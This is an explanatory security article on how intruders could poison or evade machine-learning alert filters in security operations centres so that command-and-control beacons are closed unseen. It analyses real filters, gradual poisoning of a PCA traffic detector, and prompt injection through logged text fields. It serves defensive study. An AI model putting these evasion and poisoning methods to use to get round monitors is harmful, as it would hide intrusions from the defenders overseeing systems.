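# How attackers could make machine-learning alert filters dismiss command-and-control traffic, and how to prevent it

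## How a security alert gets dismissed and where an attacker can interfere

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Security software raises far more alerts than the team can read, and most of them have harmless causes, so some SOCs use a machine-learning model, called a false-positive filter, to close the alerts that look benign. No analyst examines the closed alerts. An intruder who can influence what the filter learns, reads or measures may therefore stay hidden even though the organisation's sensors detected the intrusion. Command-and-control (C2) traffic, which carries an intruder's orders to compromised machines and data back from them, is well suited to this attack because much of it resembles the routine traffic of ordinary software.

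Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment on a laptop, and the program inside starts contacting a server on the internet every five minutes to check for commands. This repeated short connection is called a beacon. A network sensor records each connection as an event, so the laptop adds 288 of these events a day to the millions that the rest of the organisation produces. A detector, which is a rule or model that reads events, picks up the regular timing and raises an alert. Without a filter, the alert would go to a person. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: tier 1 analysts do the triage, a quick first look that ends in closing the alert or escalating it; tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts; and tier 3 analysts hunt for threats that raised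 no alert and do the forensic work.

With a filter in place, the model processes the alert before an analyst does. The alert's fields look much like those of several hundred earlier alerts about a software updater. Analysts closed all of those, so the filter closes this one too. Five minutes later the laptop beacons again. The detector raised an alert and the evidence is in the logs, but nobody has looked at it.

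Security teams build machine-learning alert filters because most alerts are not linked to a genuine incident. *Will AI replace SOC analysts?* (Soldatov, 2024) gives 2023 figures for the monitoring service that the security company Kaspersky runs for its clients. The clients' systems produced billions of events a day, which led to 431,512 alerts over the year. Of those alerts, 32,294 (about 7.5%) were linked to a genuine incident.

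### What a beacon looks like on the network

Defenders usually cannot read C2 traffic because it is encrypted. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) notes that unless an organisation decrypts its own outbound traffic, an inspection tool such as Suricata has only handshake metadata and flow statistics to work with. Defenders therefore rely more on timing. For example, RITA, a tool for finding beacons in connection logs, measures how regular the gaps are between connections from each source to each destination.

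One of its measures is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of how far each gap lies from the median gap. Suppose the laptop's last five gaps were 300, 301, 299, 300 and 1,800 seconds, the last one long because the owner closed the lid. The median gap is 300 seconds, the distances from it are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1,500, and their median is 1 second. The standard deviation of the same gaps is about 600 seconds, so a detector that relied on it would find little regularity. RITA converts regularity into a score between 0 and 1, and malware often adds jitter, a random variation in the gap, to keep that score low.

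Unfortunately, an update checker has the same rhythm. So do mail clients, licence checks and the monitoring agents that IT departments install themselves.

The other signs have the same weakness. A *destination* looks suspicious if no other machine in the organisation contacts it or if its domain was registered last week, but a specialist program in one department may also use a server that nobody else does, and legitimate services routinely set up new domains. The *volume* of a beacon is small and steady, with a short request and a short reply, until the intruder sends an order or takes data out. A program checking for updates produces a very similar exchange. The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, can reveal malware that looks up machine-generated names or hides data inside the lookups, but content delivery networks and some antivirus products also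 produce long, random-looking names. The opening handshake of an *encrypted* connection gives clues about the software that made it, but malware that uses a common encryption library can leave much the same clues as any other program that uses it.

The laptop's beacon differs from the updater's mainly in that somebody installed the updater on purpose. Practitioners call an alert a benign trigger when the detector correctly matched its pattern but the activity was legitimate. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, and found that they attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers. The samples are small, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, points the same way. It analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing centre at the University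 of Illinois. Benign triggers made up 49 per cent, failed attack attempts at least 27 per cent, and alerts from successful attacks 0.01 per cent.

A filter trained on analysts' past verdicts learns from many examples of explanations that the organisation accepts and very few of real intrusions. An attacker's traffic then needs to resemble activity that this particular SOC is used to dismissing, more than it needs to resemble harmless traffic in general.

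### Measuring errors when attacks are rare

A false positive is an alert about harmless activity, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that raise an alert. The base rate is the proportion of attacks among the events a detector examines, and it affects precision more than most people expect.

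If a detector flags 99 per cent of malicious connections and 1 per cent of harmless ones, and 100 connections in a million are malicious, it raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is just under 1 per cent. The same detector would have a precision of 98.5 per cent on test data in which 40 per cent of the samples are attacks, a share that *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports for one research data set. This difference is a good reason to distrust high precision figures from balanced benchmarks.

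A filter's serious error is the false negative, in which it closes an alert about a real attack. Ndichu and colleagues state the design goal as closing as many alerts as possible while keeping the false-negative rate within a set limit, typically below 2 per cent in production systems. If there are 100,000 alerts a day and 0.01 per cent are about real attacks, that is ten a day, and a filter with a 2 per cent false-negative rate would close one of them every five days on average. Overall accuracy is a nearly worthless measure here, because a filter that closed every alert would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

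The Illinois base rate should not be applied to every SOC, because it comes from network alerts at one research centre with an unusually open network. In Kaspersky's figures, about 7.5 per cent of alerts were linked to an incident. That is several hundred times the Illinois rate, presumably in part because the two organisations use different criteria for when an event counts as an alert.

### Why SOCs let software close alerts

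The supercomputing centre's SOC had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a system for investigating attacks, reports from a user study that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. Most alerts need less time, but even at one minute each, 24,000 alerts would take 400 hours, and nine people on eight-hour shifts work a total of 72 hours a day. From 2020, a router at the Illinois SOC automatically handled some of these alerts by blocking the addresses involved.

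Without a filter, analysts could not realistically review every alert with care. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts cope with a constant stream of poor alerts by writing blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on their tools' scores. People also dismiss real attacks. Yang and colleagues recall that in the breach of the retailer Target, alerts fired in time but the security operations center did not act on them.

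How sure should a filter be before it closes an alert? Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, treat this as a question of cost. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is malicious. Closing it risks a missed attack, with expected cost *p* × C_FN, and escalating it risks wasted work, with expected cost (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Escalation is the cheaper choice whenever *p* is at least

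C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The factor of ten is an assumption from a simulation on a public benchmark, and it seems low to me for a real intrusion. At the Illinois base rate, a SOC would have to treat a missed attack as roughly 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify keeping an average alert open.

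The threshold also determines how far an attacker must lower the filter's estimate. If the threshold is 9 per cent, making the beacon look harmless enough to lower the estimate from 12 per cent to 8 per cent gets the alert closed.

### Three different ways to miss the laptop

*The detector never fired.* A filter plays no part in this failure, since it never receives an alert. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with their alert data, four left no network alert that would have revealed them. Defenders sometimes create the gap themselves. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, and counts exclusions, the exceptions that maintainers write into a rule to stop it firing on a known harmless program. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times,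 and the paper estimates that 86.7 per cent are still in force after three years. A program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 per cent of the exclusions that depend on a file path simply by having the right file name. These rules are written by hand rather than learned, but they show how easily a sensible local decision to ignore something becomes permanent.

*The filter erred by chance.* In this case, repeated alerts help the defender. If each alert about the laptop had an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrongly closed, the chance of wrongly closing three in a row would be 8 in a million. Real errors are never fully independent, because alerts about the same beacon resemble each other, but an intruder who triggers many alerts still has many chances of being caught. In one compromise at the supercomputing centre, a hijacked database server set off about 1,100 alerts, of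 which 1,069 concerned attempts to log in to outside machines. If a filter had closed 1,000 of them, analysts would still have had about 100 to examine.

*The filter errs systematically on one attacker's activity.* Repeated alerts then give no protection, because tomorrow's alert has the same features as today's and gets the same verdict. The result is a lost attack, meaning one that was detected but has no open alert left after filtering. This barely changes the overall statistics. If the filter closes ten alerts about one intruder on a day with 100,000 alerts, the share of closed alerts rises by only 0.01 percentage points. A gap in the training data can cause such errors, and an attacker may benefit by luck. But this is also the kind of error an attacker can set out to cause, which is the concern here.

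### Where the attacker can reach the filter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary for such attacks. It defines poisoning as an attack at the training stage, in which the attacker either inserts or modifies some of the training samples (data poisoning) or controls the model and its parameters (model poisoning). In evasion, which happens after deployment, the attacker modifies the sample that the model has to judge but not the model. A backdoor attack combines poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, during training and later includes it in the activity that they want the model to misjudge.

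Filters that use a language model give attackers another way to interfere, because the model reads text that attackers can write. Prompt injection is text in the model's input data that the model treats as an instruction. A cover story is a plausible but false explanation, without any instruction, that the attacker puts in a field they control.

| Point of influence | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs | Kind of attack |
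|---|---|---|---|
| Training history and labels | The past alerts and verdicts from which the filter learns | A machine whose activity the SOC records during the training period; to change labels directly, access to the SOC's own case records | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| The model as supplied | Model parameters or training code, before the SOC installs them | A position at the supplier, or write access to the files on their way to the SOC | Model poisoning |
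| The traffic | Timing, size and destination of connections | Control of the malware and its server, which the intruder already has | Evasion |
| Text fields in logs | File names, command lines and other strings that end up in the alert | The ability to choose a string that gets logged, from the infected machine or sometimes from outside | Prompt injection or cover story |
| The analyst | The verdict that a person records | Enough harmless look-alike alerts to make closing them a habit, or direct contact with the analyst | Deception of a person, which may then poison the labels |

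These attacks require very different levels of access. Anyone who controls the laptop can already change its traffic and many of the strings it produces. Tampering with a supplied model requires a separate intrusion elsewhere. Manipulating the training history falls between the two, requiring patience more than privileges as long as the SOC keeps retraining the filter on recent alerts.

An attacker who poisons the history this way normally does not choose the labels. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning and consider it a realistic threat model. They give the example of malware classification, where attackers can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. In a SOC, the analyst supplies them. If an intruder's early, harmless-looking connections raise alerts and an analyst closes them, the analyst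 has labeled them honestly, but the training data still include the examples the intruder wanted. The last row of the table therefore feeds back into the first.

The attacker also has handicaps. Many evasion methods work by querying a model repeatedly, and recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries according to the taxonomy, but a SOC's filter doesn't send its verdicts to outsiders. An intruder can do little more than check whether the laptop is still connected the next day. If it is, the filter may have closed the alert, no detector may have fired, or an analyst may be quietly watching. The altered traffic must also still work as C2, which rules out many changes that would fool a model in theory. It is hard to say how much these handicaps protect real filters. Ndichu and colleagues, who surveyed 87 core studies, call adversarial evasion of alert filters critical and underexplored,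 and note that studies of filters in production seldom report the common defences against it.

### The public incident record

As of March 2025, none of the real-world poisoning and evasion cases that Vassilev and colleagues list for predictive models involves an attacker manipulating a SOC's learned filter to hide C2. The case with the most similar method is a series of attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails so that later malicious ones would get through. The closest case in subject is an evasion of a deep-learning detector for C2 traffic, reported by Palo Alto Networks, but the taxonomy classes it as a demonstration by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild. Some malware also carries text aimed at AI analysis tools, but that doesn't mean it gets a SOC's alerts closed. The evidence for this threat therefore comes from experiments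 and related incidents. I would not take much reassurance from the lack of a listed case, because a SOC whose filter had closed every alert about an intruder would have little reason to look for one.

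## Two working filters that learn which alerts to close

The security companies Sophos and Broadcom each run a false-positive filter for their customers, and their researchers have published how the filters work. Sophos's filter, AACT, learns from how analysts handled similar past alerts. Broadcom's, Carbon Filter, compares the command that started a program with millions of commands that set off earlier alerts. Neither filter examines network traffic, so an intruder's beacon reaches them only as an alert with a category, a machine, a user and a program.

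### AACT: what analysts did last time

Sophos monitors the networks of many organisations as a paid service. Its analysts either put an alert into an investigation, which they send to the customer with advice, or close it as benign. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model that predicts which the analyst would do.

AACT treats two alerts as similar if they belong to the same category, which usually means that the same rule in the same detector raised them. It also treats them as similar if they come from the same customer and share an entity, such as a user account, a machine or a program. For each category it then computes an investigation rate:

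investigation rate = alerts that analysts investigated / alerts that analysts triaged

AACT calculates this over the past day, week and month, for the individual customer and for all customers together, and does the same for the share of alerts that analysts labelled malicious. For entities, it takes the highest rate among those named in the alert, so one recently compromised account is enough to raise the score. Other inputs are the time since the category last appeared at this customer or on these entities, the number of entities involved, and how late in an attack the suspected technique usually comes.

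Suppose the laptop's beacon falls into a category called "regular connections to one server". The software updater has produced 200 such alerts at this customer in the past month, and analysts investigated four of them. The beacon's alert therefore starts with an investigation rate of 2 per cent, whatever the connection carries. Turcotte and colleagues chose this design with good reason, because an address that is malicious this week may be harmless next month. A model that memorised addresses would need constant retraining, while one that uses analysts' recent decisions can adapt without it.

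The model combines these inputs using gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It outputs a probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, AACT closes the alert before it reaches the queue.

In tests on Sophos's own data, the model missed about 22 per cent of the alerts that analysts had investigated when the threshold was 0.5. A lower threshold cut the misses to 1.5 per cent, but AACT then removed only 34 per cent of the alerts in the test data. The test data left out 728,834 alerts that an AACT model already in service had closed. Including them raises the reduction to about 74 per cent.

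### What 1.36 per cent is a share of

Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 per cent of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36 per cent. Sophos estimated that rate by sending analysts an audit sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, spread across the different alert categories.

The 1.36 per cent appears to be the share of alerts deserving investigation that AACT wrongly closed, because in Turcotte and colleagues' results on a public data set, the false-negative rate and the recall add up to 100 per cent. On that reading, AACT wrongly closed probably about 5,700 alerts in six months, assuming that analysts investigate about 13 per cent of all alerts, as they did in the data set that Turcotte and colleagues describe. If 1.36 per cent were instead the share of closed alerts that were mistakes, the number would be nearly 26,000.

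Most of these errors did no lasting damage. Turcotte and colleagues traced the wrongly closed alerts to the security events behind them, and in all but two cases the same event had also produced alerts that AACT judged correctly. This is the best evidence in the filter's favour, because the filter hides an attack only if it closes every alert about it. In both exceptions, analysts had mislabelled alerts.

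However, the two missed events came to light because somebody reported them afterwards, so the count would not include an intrusion that nobody noticed. Sophos also relies on analysts' judgement to decide whether the closures in the audit sample were correct. If the analyst who checks the laptop's alert mistakes the beacon for the updater, Sophos records a correct closure.

### Carbon Filter: how common the command is

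Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on each machine and raises an alert when the activity matches a rule. Over one week, a large Broadcom customer received between 38 million and 82 million alerts a day. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting such alerts by command line, the text that starts a program and sets its options. The premise is that a few routine commands, repeated on thousands of machines, cause a large share of the false alarms.

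Carbon Filter first hashes the command line, turning it into a short digest. With an ordinary hash, changing one character gives a completely different digest. Carbon Filter instead uses TLSH, a similarity hash that gives similar texts similar digests. In one example, two commands that differ only in the website they contact are 23 units apart, while an unrelated suspicious command is more than 370 units from either.

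During training, a *clustering* algorithm groups digests that lie close together and stops enlarging a cluster when its radius passes 50 units. The researchers tried limits from 30 to 70. A larger limit gives fewer clusters to search, but the alerts in each are less alike. A month of customer data contained 102 million alerts with about 33 million distinct command lines. Hashing reduced these to roughly 763,000 digests, and clustering reduced the digests to 16,299 clusters. More than half of the alerts fell into 1,638 of those clusters.

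When a new alert arrives, a *nearest-neighbour search* looks for the cluster whose centre is closest to the alert's digest. The search is approximate, which makes it fast enough to handle about 5,500 alerts a second. In tests, it found about 96 per cent of the matches that an exhaustive search would have found.

Oliver and colleagues expected attackers to imitate legitimate commands, so a matching command line alone does not close the alert. For each cluster, the filter keeps a profile of 28 security features, including the program's reputation, digital signature, location on disk and user name. It runs an *outlier check* against this profile and treats the alert as false only if every feature is normal for the cluster. An unsigned program in an unusual folder would fail the check even if its command line matched.

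Alerts that match no cluster go to *frequency scoring*. The filter counts how often the command line, and the combination of the program with the program that launched it, appeared in alerts over the past seven days on the same device, in the organisation and across all customers. It converts each count *f* into a rarity value:

F = 1 / (1 + log(1 + f))

With natural logarithms, F is 1 for something never seen before, 0.32 after seven alerts and 0.18 after 99. If the laptop raises one alert a day, repetition alone reduces its device-level rarity by two-thirds in a week.

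The organisation-level values are harder to reduce. The filter multiplies each of them by ln(N/n), where N is the number of devices in the organisation and n is the number on which the alert occurs. In an organisation with 1,000 devices, the multiplier is 6.9 for an alert on one device and 0.7 for an alert on 500. The final score is a weighted sum of the six values, and the filter closes alerts that score below 0.5.

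### Two versions of Carbon Filter's error rate

Oliver and colleagues report that Carbon Filter removes 82 per cent of false alerts while misclassifying at most 0.1 per cent of malicious ones. Their detailed results do not support the 0.1 per cent figure. The filter kept every malicious alert among those that Broadcom's threat analysts had labelled, but it removed 58 of the 1,003 malicious alerts from the company's managed service, or almost 6 per cent.

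The 0.1 per cent may be the share of removed alerts that were malicious. In the managed-service data, the filter removed 68,381 alerts, of which 58, or 0.08 per cent, were malicious. That share is reasonable to measure, but it mostly reflects how rare attacks are among the alerts. The more relevant figure for someone who wants to know how many malicious alerts the filter closes is 5.7 per cent, which is more than fifty times as high.

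Even that number is based on little data. The managed service supplied only 88 malicious alerts, and the researchers duplicated alerts to match how often each kind occurs in reality. If they had copied all 88 equally often, the 58 errors would correspond to about five original alerts.

The conference version of *Carbon Filter* (Inam, Oliver and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter as already in use by thousands of customers and adds the word "secure" to the title. Its abstract gives figures for speed and accuracy but none for resistance to an attacker who targets the filter. In the 2024 preprint, Oliver and colleagues do include some security reasoning. Besides the outlier check, they describe a safeguard in which the filter marks a cluster as contaminated once someone finds a malicious alert in it, then sends all later alerts that match the cluster to frequency scoring. They also concede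 that the approach might struggle with highly sophisticated attacks that imitate nearly every aspect of normal behaviour, such as the SolarWinds compromise, in which intruders hid their code in a software supplier's product.

These are sensible safeguards against ordinary attackers. But the contamination rule only helps after somebody has recognised an attack, and Oliver and colleagues expect common attack techniques to form their own clusters over time. In the example of the two similar commands, a different destination barely changed the digest, and the security features that the preprint names describe the program and its user, not the server it contacts. A C2 beacon to a new server might therefore pass as benign if everything else about the program was ordinary.

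### Which evidence an intruder can influence

Both filters use evidence that is usually sound. A category of alert that analysts have closed hundreds of times is probably harmless, and so is a command that runs on half the machines in a company. But an intruder can influence much of this evidence without access to the filter.

| Evidence of harmlessness | How an intruder could influence it | Safeguard |
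|---|---|---|
| AACT: analysts closed earlier alerts in the category | Keep activity within a category that analysts already dismiss, or raise look-alike alerts until they do | Audit sample; separate rates for the machines and accounts involved |
| AACT: analysts have not recently investigated the machine or account | Work from a machine or account with a clean record | The highest rate among all entities in the alert counts |
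| Carbon Filter: the command line resembles common ones | Start a program in an ordinary-looking way | Check of 28 other security features |
| Carbon Filter: the alert is frequent | Let the same alert recur, or spread to more machines | Extra weight for alerts confined to few machines |

AACT sets an entity's investigation rate to zero if the entity has no triaged alerts in the period, the same value it gives an entity whose alerts analysts have always closed. Other inputs can help the model tell the two apart, such as the time since the category last appeared on that entity, but a filter should not treat missing evidence about a machine as a good record. Turcotte and colleagues mention that a statistical prior would be a more principled choice.

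Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk of sophisticated attackers evading AACT to be low. They argue that an attacker would have to imitate the activity behind benign alerts consistently enough to trick analysts into labelling the alerts benign, and that the resulting error would be the analysts' own. They also think such attackers are more likely to try to avoid the detectors altogether, which is a fair point because an attacker who raises no alert doesn't need to fool a filter.

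The argument about imitation seems weaker. An attacker does not have to trick anybody if the updater has already produced hundreds of benign labels in the same category. Turcotte and colleagues found that the category's investigation rate at the customer influenced the model's predictions more than any other input. An intruder whose alerts fall into a category that analysts usually dismiss may therefore need to do little else to evade the filter, and could land in that category by luck. If the filter goes on to repeat a mistake, it makes little difference to the customer that an analyst made it first.

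### How one wrong closure leads to the next

Suppose a simplified filter closes alerts in any category with an investigation rate below 4 per cent. In the past month, analysts triaged 200 alerts about regular connections and investigated 10, a rate of 5 per cent, so the filter doesn't close alerts in that category. The infected laptop then triggers 60 alerts that look like the updater's, and the analysts close them all. The rate falls to 10 in 260, or 3.8 per cent, and the filter starts closing these alerts itself.

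If the filter also counts its own closures as benign labels, the error grows. After 240 more automatic closures, the rate falls to 10 in 500, or 2 per cent, though no person has examined any of the 240. The next model trains on those labels and learns to treat such alerts as harmless. It would then be more likely to close alerts from a second infected laptop than the earlier model was to close those from the first. How far an attacker can shift a model this way depends on the model and the data, and experiments with a network traffic detector provide some measurements.

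Sophos defends AACT against the automatic part of this loop in two ways. It trains AACT without the alerts that AACT closed, and it uses an audit sample to get fresh human labels for categories that analysts would otherwise seldom see. As a side effect, these categories have few labels, so each label has more influence. If analysts see only 20 alerts from a category in a month, one label moves the investigation rate by five percentage points.

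Analysts' decisions still feed back into AACT. Its counts of those decisions are at most five minutes out of date, so a wrong label can affect the next alert almost at once. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to categories on which several analysts agree. They are less worried about retraining, because customers report most mislabelled alerts before the next model is trained. That is plausible for an attack that locks files or empties a bank account, but customers are unlikely to report a C2 channel they don't know about. As *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out, a closed alert may receive no further review.

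Other designers have not solved the problem either. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues found no formal, auditable way to feed triage results back into a SOC's filters without the risk of "attacker-controlled blind spots". *REFINE* (2026), a newer triage system that also learns from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss alerts, assumes that nobody manipulates the data or the labels. That is a legitimate way to limit a research project, but an intruder has every reason to break the assumption when a SOC puts such a system into service.

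### What an average miss rate can hide

If a SOC receives 20 malicious alerts a day and its filter has AACT's miss rate of 1.36 per cent, the filter will wrongly close about one of them every four days on average. This is tolerable if the errors are independent, because the filter will almost certainly leave open at least one alert from an intruder who sets off several.

Suppose the errors are not independent. Over 180 days the SOC receives 3,600 malicious alerts, and the filter closes 49 of them. All 49 could come from a single intruder whose beacon raises one alert a day. The filter would then have hidden that intruder for seven weeks and made no other mistake. The miss rate is 1.36 per cent whether the errors are independent or all involve one intruder. An attacker who can make their alerts look alike to the filter will try to get them all closed.

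Sophos relies on something close to the first case. Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles*, an account of a 2026 conference talk, describes a model with the same design as AACT that closed 57,344 of 138,917 high and critical alerts in two weeks. Sophos considers a small number of false negatives acceptable because an incident typically has several alerts, and AACT's six-month record supports this for the attacks Sophos knows about.

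The same account also describes a customer's machine infected with password-stealing malware, where two genuine malware alerts received low threat scores, probably because alerts of that kind are often false. The analysts caught the infection because two other alerts, about possible password theft, scored highly, but a quiet beacon might never trigger a second kind of alert.

Vendors' accuracy figures rarely help a buyer judge how many attacks a filter would miss. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* also calls the figure in its title a "benign alert closure rate". The figure could mean that the filter closes 99.93 per cent of benign alerts, which wouldn't show how many malicious ones it closes. It could also mean that 99.93 per cent of closed alerts are benign, but a filter that closed everything could beat that in a SOC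 where attacks are rare enough. Rapid7 gives neither a miss rate nor the proportion of alerts that are malicious. An early account of a forerunner to AACT, by Sophos's research group, Sophos AI, reports a simulated 39.7 per cent drop in false-positive incidents but also gives no figure for missed attacks.

CrowdStrike, another security company, gives more detail about its own filter, which is built on a language model. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, 2026) reports an overall accuracy of 82.6 per cent on human-labelled alerts from Windows machines. CrowdStrike's accompanying post, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, adds that at the setting where the filter may close alerts automatically, it recognises 64.8 per cent of the false positives, and 98 per cent of the alerts it marks as false positives are marked correctly.

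Even so, the share of real threats that the filter closes depends on how many of the test alerts were real. These figures imply that it would close about 1.3 per cent of the real threats if they made up half of the alerts, and about 12 per cent if they made up a tenth.

All of these rates are based on alerts, but a defender mainly needs to know how many attacks were left with no open alert. The two measures can differ greatly. In a simulated pipeline in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90 per cent of the false positives but lost between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had caught.

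## Slow poisoning of a network traffic detector

A model that keeps relearning from recent activity will gradually accept much of what that activity contains. In 2008 and 2009, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Intel measured how far an attacker could exploit this in a detector retrained weekly on a large network's traffic. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presented the attack and a defence against it.

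Their detector looked for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it stops working. A beacon produces far too little traffic to register on such a detector, and the experiments did not include an alert filter. They are still relevant because the detector had no human labels and chose the data it learned from next based on its own verdicts. An alert filter that counts its own closures as benign labels also learns from its own verdicts.

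### How the detector models normal traffic

The test data came from Abilene, a research network in the United States with 12 sites where traffic entered and left. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used the average traffic volume on each of 54 links in every five-minute interval, which gives 2,016 sets of 54 numbers a week.

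These numbers tend to rise and fall together, partly because traffic from one site to another crosses several links. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses this pattern to summarise them. It finds the combination of links whose traffic varies most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The detector keeps four of these combinations, called principal components, as its model of normal traffic. It splits each new measurement into the part that the four components can reproduce and the part left over, called the residual. It raises an alert if the residual exceeds a threshold.

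A flood usually leaves a large residual because it adds traffic only to the links on its route, a pattern the four components don't normally match. But PCA gives most weight to whatever varies most, and anyone who can send traffic can create variation. The simulated attacker sent varying amounts of extra traffic (chaff) along the route of the planned flood. At the next retraining, the components shifted towards that route.

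To see why the tilt matters, suppose the flood's pattern lies at an angle of 60 degrees to the components. The residual is then sin 60°, or 87 per cent, of the flood's size. If chaff reduces the angle to 20 degrees, the residual drops to 34 per cent, and the flood has to be about two and a half times as large to set off the same alert. (The angles are invented for illustration.)

The attacker needed no access to the detector. Huang, Joseph and three colleagues, who had all worked on ANTIDOTE, wrote in their 2011 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the attacker could only add traffic, and could not delay or remove anyone else's or falsify the volume reports.

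### Evasion rates

Before any poisoning, the detector missed about 4 per cent of the test floods. In the 2008 experiments, a week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 4 per cent doubled the miss rate, and a 10 per cent increase raised it to 24 per cent. Huang and colleagues give a similar result from the later work, in which 10 per cent more traffic raised the miss rate from 3.67 to 28 per cent. The attacker in that test knew the current traffic level at only one entry point.

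The detector still caught more than two-thirds of the floods. The attacker did better by spreading the poisoning over several weeks, a method the team named Boiling Frog.

As a precaution in these tests, the operator removed everything that the current detector had flagged before each weekly retraining. The attacker therefore started with too little chaff to cause many alerts, so most of it stayed in the training data. The retrained detector tolerated slightly more, so the attacker sent slightly more the following week. Rubinstein and colleagues report that increasing the chaff by about 5 per cent a week gave the attacker a 50 per cent chance of evasion after three weeks. Slower schedules took many weeks to have a comparable effect but were harder to notice. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a 2009 abstract on the same kind of detector, likewise reports that gradual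 poisoning needs much less chaff and only moderately more time.

Gradual poisoning is hard to notice because the operator uses last week's model to clean this week's data. Each mistake makes the next model worse at identifying what to remove. Comparing consecutive weeks also shows only a small change, even if the detector has changed a lot since the first week.

PCA may be an unusually easy target. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that it was difficult to tune for practical use even without an attacker. In the 2008 experiments, keeping more components didn't help against the poisoning. The exact evasion rates are therefore a poor guide to other detectors, but any system that uses its own verdicts to choose its training data could have the same weakness.

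### The robust replacement

To defend the detector, the team replaced variance with the median absolute deviation, the measure that was unaffected by the one long gap when the laptop's owner closed the lid. They used a method called PCA-Grid to find the combinations of links along which this deviation is largest, so a few large bursts shift the model less. They also replaced the alert threshold with one derived from the Laplace distribution, in which large values are more likely than in the usual bell curve.

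Huang and colleagues report that the combined method, also called Antidote, substantially reduces the effect of outliers and can reject poisonous training data. They do not give an evasion rate for it, so their account supports the claim that it is an improvement but does not show how large the improvement is.

The defence is also limited because robust statistics assume that most of the data are sound and only a small fraction may be arbitrarily bad. If an attacker supplies most of the data, the honest measurements become the outliers. The detector's protection therefore depends on what share of its training data the attacker supplies.

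### An illustration with a running mean

A much simpler detector shows how that share matters. The following model is an illustration and does not describe a real product.

The detector keeps a running mean *m* of some measurement, such as rescaled connection size. It accepts any value within a distance *r* of the mean, raises an alert about anything further away, and updates *m* using only the values it accepts. All benign values are 0. The attacker supplies a share *v* of the data and always sends *m* + *r*, the highest value the detector will accept.

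Each accepted value *x* moves the mean by a small fraction, 1/*n*, of the distance between them:

new *m* = *m* + (*x* − *m*)/*n*

The attacker's values are always *r* above the mean, so on average they push it up by *vr*/*n* per step. The benign values pull it down by (1 − *v*)*m*/*n*. The mean settles where the two are equal:

*m* = *vr*/(1 − *v*)

With *r* = 3, an attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the data can raise the mean only to 0.16, however long they continue. An attacker who supplies 40 per cent can raise it to 2, which raises the detector's limit from 3 to 5. If *n* is 1,000, the mean reaches 1 after about 1,150 values.

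At 50 per cent the formula gives a mean of 3, which puts the benign values on the edge of the accepted range. A slight further increase makes the detector reject them. It then learns only from the attacker's values, so the attacker can move the mean as far as they like. The detector also starts raising alerts about ordinary activity while accepting the attacker's.

In practice benign values vary, which lowers the breaking point. Suppose they are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. Once the mean passes 1.5, the lowest benign values are more than 3 away from it, so the detector rejects them. Those values pulled the mean back most. Without them, an attacker with more than a third of the data can move the mean without limit, so the attacker with 40 per cent would no longer stop at 2.

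### How the theory compares

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed the same idea for measurements with many dimensions. Their detector accepts points within a fixed distance, the radius, of the centre of its training data. They derived the same limit on average movement for an attacker restricted to a share *v* of the data, *v*/(1 − *v*) radii. The attacker therefore needs at least a third of the data to move the centre by half a radius, and at least half to move it by a full radius.

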